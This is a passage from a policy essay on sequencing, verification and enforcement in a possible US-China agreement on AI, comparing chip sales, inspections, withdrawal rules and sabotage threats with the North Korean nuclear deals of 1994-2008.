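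North Korea could probably afford such a site. The $300 million for the chips is less than the lowest estimate of what its overseas workers earned for the government in 2025. But buying that many chips through smugglers would be difficult, and the site would use about three times the electricity that the small Yongbyon reactor was designed to generate. Foreign analysts also watch North Korea's industrial buildings closely.

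It would be much easier for North Korea to download a freely available model or steal a better one. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025, so the country has people with some of the skills needed to steal a model. It could then run the model on a modest number of chips, at home or in data centers abroad whose operators did not know who their customer was.

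## In what order should an AI agreement's steps come, and what follows a violation?

Suppose China offered to admit inspectors to its data centers in return for advanced chips that the United States now refuses to sell. Whichever side went first would take a risk. China could install the chips and then find reasons to delay the inspectors, or the United States could learn where the data centers were and how they worked and then find reasons to delay the chips. North Korea and the United States had a similar dispute in 2008, when they could not agree whether sampling should come before or after further concessions.

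Splitting the exchange into small steps reduces the risk. The United States could sell 100,000 chips in ten lots of 10,000, with a round of inspections before each lot. If China expelled the inspectors after the third lot, it would keep 30,000 chips but not receive the other 70,000. China's incentive to allow inspections would weaken towards the end, because no more chips would follow the tenth lot and both governments could foresee this. China therefore has to keep receiving some benefit for as long as the inspections last.

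The other side's restraint is one such benefit. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued in 2026 that efforts to control AI need time most of all, and that the United States and China could help create it through talks. If each country slows down only while the other does, neither has to deliver anything, and either can stop slowing down. But each needs a way to know that the other has slowed down.

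### What a government can take back

Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea was to receive fuel oil and reactors. The oil came in shipments, so KEDO, the consortium supplying it, could stop deliveries within weeks in 2002. Nobody could have taken back a finished reactor, so the United States planned to hold back the key components.

The steps in an AI agreement differ in the same way.

| Step | Can the giver reverse it? | What the other side keeps |
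|---|---|---|
| Selling chips | No | The chips, which typically last a few years |
| Selling chip-making equipment | No | The ability to make chips for many years |
| Sharing model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model | No | A copy that it can copy again |
| Renting out computing power | Yes, almost at once | Anything it has already trained and downloaded |
| Selling chips that need a renewable licence | Yes, when the licence runs out | Chips it can't use, unless it breaks the lock |
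| Pausing training | Yes, at once | Any lead it gained by training in secret |
| Declaring sites and chips | No | The information |
| Admitting inspectors | Yes, at once | Whatever they have learned |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would normally let members sell each other chips, but selling chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Otherwise a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. The treaty's executive council could also cap yearly chip production so that no country could stockpile chips before withdrawing.

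Rented computing power is the easiest reward to withdraw, so the buyer will value it less. China would probably keep developing its own chips as insurance, much as North Korea kept its reprocessing equipment in working order throughout the freeze. Withdrawing a reward can also end the whole deal. North Korea gave the loss of fuel oil shipments as its reason for restarting its reactor. The agreement therefore needs a written rule for when one side may withdraw a reward.

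A pause can't be fully reversed. If one country secretly trains AI models during a six-month pause, the other can resume work the day it finds out, but it has still lost six months. An honest government therefore needs nearly as much early proof of compliance for a pause as it would before selling chips.

Proving compliance is often irreversible too, since a rival cannot unlearn the location of a data center. Harack and colleagues suggest that cryptographic escrow, which locks up compliance data for later checking, could ease an inspected state's security fears. For instance, a government could hand over its whole chip register in encrypted form on the first day, then release the keys to the entries inspectors picked at random. The government could not alter the register afterwards, and its rival would see only a small part at a time.

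### One possible schedule

The schedule below is illustrative, though some of its dates come from the draft treaty. The United States and China would both be inspected, but only the United States would be selling chips.

| Step | When | What the inspected state could hold back | What the other side could hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | From signature | Records it deletes before anyone has a hash of them | Very little, since it has promised nothing yet |
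| Declare and count chips | Largest clusters at once, the rest by day 120 | Undeclared clusters | Its own intelligence about where the chips are |
| Monitor declared sites | As each site is declared | Access to rooms, cables and logs | Rented computing power |
| Inspect suspected sites | First visit by day 180 | Entry to the site | Licensed chips |
| Release larger rewards | After the first visits, in lots | Any further cooperation | The remaining lots |

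Preserving records comes first because it costs little and reveals almost nothing. It would also test good faith early, since inspectors would know within days if an operator had not handed over its hashes.

Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and require an update at least every 90 days. In an appendix, they allow more time for the smallest clusters. States would register clusters of 10,000 or more chips on the first day, 1,000 by day 10 and 100 by day 100, but those of 16 only in the second year. The order reflects how quickly clusters of each size could break the proposed limit of 10^24 operations. They calculate that 10,000 chips would need 1.2 days, 100 chips 117 days and 16 chips two years, assuming a fast, low-precision number format. They acknowledge that a staged count gives states more chances to hide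 chips.

The other side should keep its estimates secret until it receives the declaration. Otherwise, the declaring state could list only the sites it knows its rival has found. If the estimates stay secret, any site it omits might be one its rival already knows about.

Monitoring is the step most likely to run late. Shih and colleagues say that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. If rewards depended on an unfinished sensor, the agreement would have the same weakness as the Agreed Framework, whose inspections depended on progress at a construction site. To address this, the draft treaty requires owners to switch off any AI chips that inspectors cannot monitor well enough, so the owners would want the monitoring equipment finished quickly. Much of the burden would fall on American companies because they have more chips, so Washington might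 insist on starting with methods that already work, such as counting chips and slowing the links between them.

The first visit to a suspected site should happen before either side has a serious accusation to make. Under the draft treaty, each country could face up to 20 challenge inspections a year. If both sides made a few routine requests early, later ones would seem less hostile, and a government would find it harder to demand compensation for access, as North Korea did at Kumchang-ri. The early visits would also test whether the two sides agreed on what inspectors could do inside. The United States should not release ordinary, unlicensed chips until at least one such visit has gone well.

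China would have little reason to wait through four steps for a reward at the fifth. The reactors promised to North Korea were years late, and North Korea used the delay to justify postponing inspections. Small rewards could therefore start earlier. China could get rented computing power after the declaration and licensed chips once monitoring was working. Chip-making equipment should come last, if at all.

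Each step would also need both a condition and a final date. With only a condition, either side could stall. The North Korean deal, for example, left plenty of room to argue about when a "significant portion" of a reactor project was complete. A state could also skip its part and still be owed the reward if the step had only a date. If the condition was still unmet on the final date, both sides could return to the terms of the previous step.

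Governments are far from agreeing to a schedule like this. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path that starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders, followed by yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and only then by negotiations on limits. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, discusses a more modest idea that he considers pragmatic, "AI safety in parallel". Measures that each government takes at home raise few sequencing problems because neither has to wait for the other, but they give a rival little assurance.

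According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced the new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit, but Washington had issued no parallel statement. Separate American and North Korean accounts caused trouble in 2008 and 2012, so a joint text would be a sensible first step.

### How fast a challenge would have to be

The first inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration appeared in July 1992, and the IAEA found the country in non-compliance nine months later, on 1 April 1993. The disputed plutonium did not become more dangerous in that time.

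AI changes much faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. After *n* months, it will have grown by a factor of:

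2^(*n*/3.6)

| Delay | Where it comes from | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | Draft treaty: five days to explain, one day to open the site | 4 per cent |
| 120 days | Draft treaty: deadline for declaring chips | 2.1-fold |
| 9 months | The dispute of 1992–93 | 5.7-fold |
| 12 months | Draft treaty: notice of withdrawal | 10-fold |

These figures probably overstate what a hidden project could gain. METR's tasks are mostly about software, a longer time horizon is not the same as greater danger, and a secret team with few chips might not keep up with the industry. But the figures show that by the time a procedure as slow as the IAEA's ended, the model could be very different from the one that prompted the complaint.

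A challenge can stop a training run only if there is time to notice the run, settle the dispute and respond before the run ends. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. If inspectors became suspicious on the first day and the dispute lasted as long as the one with North Korea in 1992–93, they would have a few weeks left to act. If better methods cut the run to 48 days, it would end long before the dispute was settled.

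No procedure is fast enough if the limit is much lower. The same site could exceed the draft treaty's limit in about three days. The treaty sets its limit low partly to leave a margin, so a single breach would not necessarily produce a dangerous model. But with a limit that low, an agreement has to rely mainly on counting chips beforehand and on the fear of later discovery to deal with hidden sites.

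Most of the delay in 1992–93 came before the formal procedure began. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, spent about seven months asking for explanations and negotiating a voluntary visit before he requested a special inspection. The IAEA found North Korea in non-compliance 51 days after that request. Deadlines that start with a formal complaint would not have shortened most of that delay, so an AI agreement's deadlines should start when inspectors first record a discrepancy.

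The draft treaty sets short deadlines after a complaint. The accused government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the executive council then calls for an inspection, the government has 24 hours to open the site. But the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision, so a dispute could stall indefinitely at that stage.

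During those 24 hours, other members could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers of the common eight-chip type, so emptying the building unnoticed would be hard. Deleting the files would take far less time, so inspectors might find the chips but no record of how they had been used. The agreement would therefore have to count possession of undeclared chips as a violation by itself.

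Very short deadlines also make managed access harder, because the host needs time to cover screens and put away secret documents. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to want short delays and inspected states to want longer ones, though both may benefit from a quick cycle because frequent checks make cooperation more robust. Nobody would have to make an accusation if, as they suggest for chips in sealed containers, losing contact for a set number of seconds automatically sent the container back for inspection.

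### Penalties and prevention

Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated penalties, such as closer inspection or the suspension of access to each other's markets. He points out that if monitors detect a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the agreement "provides information, not a warning". Graduated penalties suit late paperwork and small discrepancies because they let a government respond without ending the deal. They are less likely to stop a government that has already decided to break out of the agreement. Closing a market also hurts the companies that sell there, which will press their own government to reopen it.

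A penalty is more useful if it limits what the violator can do next. Closer inspection might do that, but a tariff would not. Stopping oil shipments in 2002 punished North Korea but led Washington to lose the plutonium freeze.

Denying chips would limit a violator directly but slowly, since the chips it already had would keep working until they wore out. The United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, so it would have to relax those controls before it could threaten to reimpose them. China's own chip production would weaken the threat further.

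Prevention would work faster than penalties after a violation. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare it with payroll tax, which employers withhold before workers receive their wages. Fines and seizures are like collecting unpaid tax later. To prevent violations, chips could have built-in caps on the operations they perform, or need a licence that somebody must keep renewing. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready to use, particularly those that need changes to hardware. A state would also try to defeat these controls, and it would have time to practise on chips in its own buildings.

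### Rules for leaving

The draft treaty would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year the departing state would have to send its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment out of the country, or disable them permanently, under supervision. After leaving, it could still face action if it tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues recognise that North Korea is a hard case for such rules, because sanctions did not stop its programme after it left the NPT. A government that wants to build a forbidden model has no reason to give up its chips first. North Korea avoided most of the NPT's notice period by counting the notice it had given in 1993. A clause stating that suspended notice does not count would prevent that argument, but it would not keep inspectors on site.

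A state would find it harder to leave the agreement if it didn't fully control its chips. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut off the other's clusters, but they leave these out of their draft, which keeps to what they call minimal deterrence. Such a switch would be an obvious target for hackers, and in a military crisis either government might use it for reasons unrelated to AI limits. Harack and colleagues discuss a similar idea, giving a rival control over chip licences, and compare it to the mutual vulnerability that supports nuclear deterrence. The comparison would probably alarm a company whose customers depended on those chips, though it may reassure strategists.

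A less drastic option is to place some computing power in a neutral country, so that a state would lose it by leaving the agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides could move chips there gradually and at the same pace. North Korea's used fuel, by contrast, stayed at Yongbyon throughout the freeze, so the country still had the plutonium when the agreement collapsed. Neutral sites would be most useful for training, since governments are unlikely to send military systems abroad.

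### The threat of sabotage

The draft treaty also allows "protective actions". If a member had credible evidence that somebody was developing superintelligence, it could respond with cyberattacks, seizures or, as a last resort, military strikes. It would publish the action's purpose and the conditions for stopping, and other members would agree not to retaliate. The executive council would review the action afterwards. But the attacker would decide for itself whether the evidence was credible, and a country whose data center had just been destroyed would find it very hard to keep its promise not to retaliate.

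Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think such threats already restrain the major powers without a treaty. They argue that a government would rather sabotage a rival's project than risk domination by that rival or a disaster if the rival lost control of its AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and describe responses escalating from spying and hidden interference in training runs to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and wider conflict. They also argue that states will break treaties not backed by the threat of force, and that the threat of sabotage gives a government leverage to demand inspections.

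This would avoid the sequencing problem, because neither side would have to deliver anything first, but detection would still be a problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the arrangement is stable only if both sides can see enough of each other's projects and can sabotage them. A government can't deter work at a site it doesn't know about, and one with poor information might attack an ordinary data center.

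*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the threats could lead to military escalation. If AI also made projects much harder to infiltrate or hack, governments could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to reduce the risks by agreeing on the escalation ladder in advance and building data centers away from cities.

The nuclear record gives limited support for sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists American cyber sabotage of North Korea's programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's among the precedents, but both countries went on enriching uranium. Bombing Iran's declared sites in 2025 did more damage, but inspectors then lost track of its most highly enriched uranium. Neither country could threaten the United States as China can, and the danger to Seoul alone made Washington very reluctant to attack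 North Korea in 1994. The threat of force may persuade a weaker state to accept inspections. Between nuclear powers, a threat of covert interference is more believable than a threat of missile strikes, but even covert interference would give the target a reason to hide its data centers better.

### Who decides that there has been a breach?

The UN Security Council would be a poor judge of a dispute between the United States and China, since both can veto its decisions. The draft treaty's executive council has the same weakness, because it would initially consist of only those two countries and both would have to consent to a challenge inspection. If the United States suspected a site in China, China could block the inspection without formally refusing entry. The IAEA's Board at least did not need North Korea's consent to find it in non-compliance.

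The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. A two-member council could similarly let either member order a visit, up to the yearly limit. This would settle who can order an inspection but not who interprets the results. Daley argues that no cryptographic protocol can decide whom a government should trust to judge ambiguous evidence. He suggests that a panel trusted by both sides assess how well the monitoring methods work. The panel would publish its conclusions but keep its methods secret.

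Bilateral enforcement needs no vote, because each government would judge the other's conduct and suspend its own concessions if dissatisfied. This can work between countries of similar strength, because both have something to lose, but it can also leave both without information, as it did under New START.

The countries that make advanced chips, memory and chip-making machines could also act without the Security Council by ending sales to a violator, much as KEDO's members stopped oil shipments to North Korea. This would be a serious penalty for most countries, but it would be far less effective against the United States, which has the most chips and close ties to the other suppliers. China would see that only one of the two main parties could face punishment, and would have good reason to reject the arrangement.

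A veto in the Security Council blocks a penalty, but under a chip licensing scheme a veto could impose one. If running a large cluster required a new licence every month, approved by every party, any party could switch the chips off by refusing. The accused state could not prevent this, but its rival could abuse the power. Harack and colleagues note that requiring unanimous approval gives every key holder a veto, and they say other voting rules deserve serious consideration.

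A time limit on withholding licences would reduce the scope for abuse. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body make urgent changes to thresholds for 30 days, after which they lapse unless the executive council approves them. Under the same limit, either government could withhold licences for up to 30 days while inspectors visited a suspected site, and would then have to renew them unless the visit had confirmed a violation. In a false alarm like Kumchang-ri, the accused country would lose at most a month of computing on the affected chips, and it could shorten the interruption by letting the inspectors in sooner.
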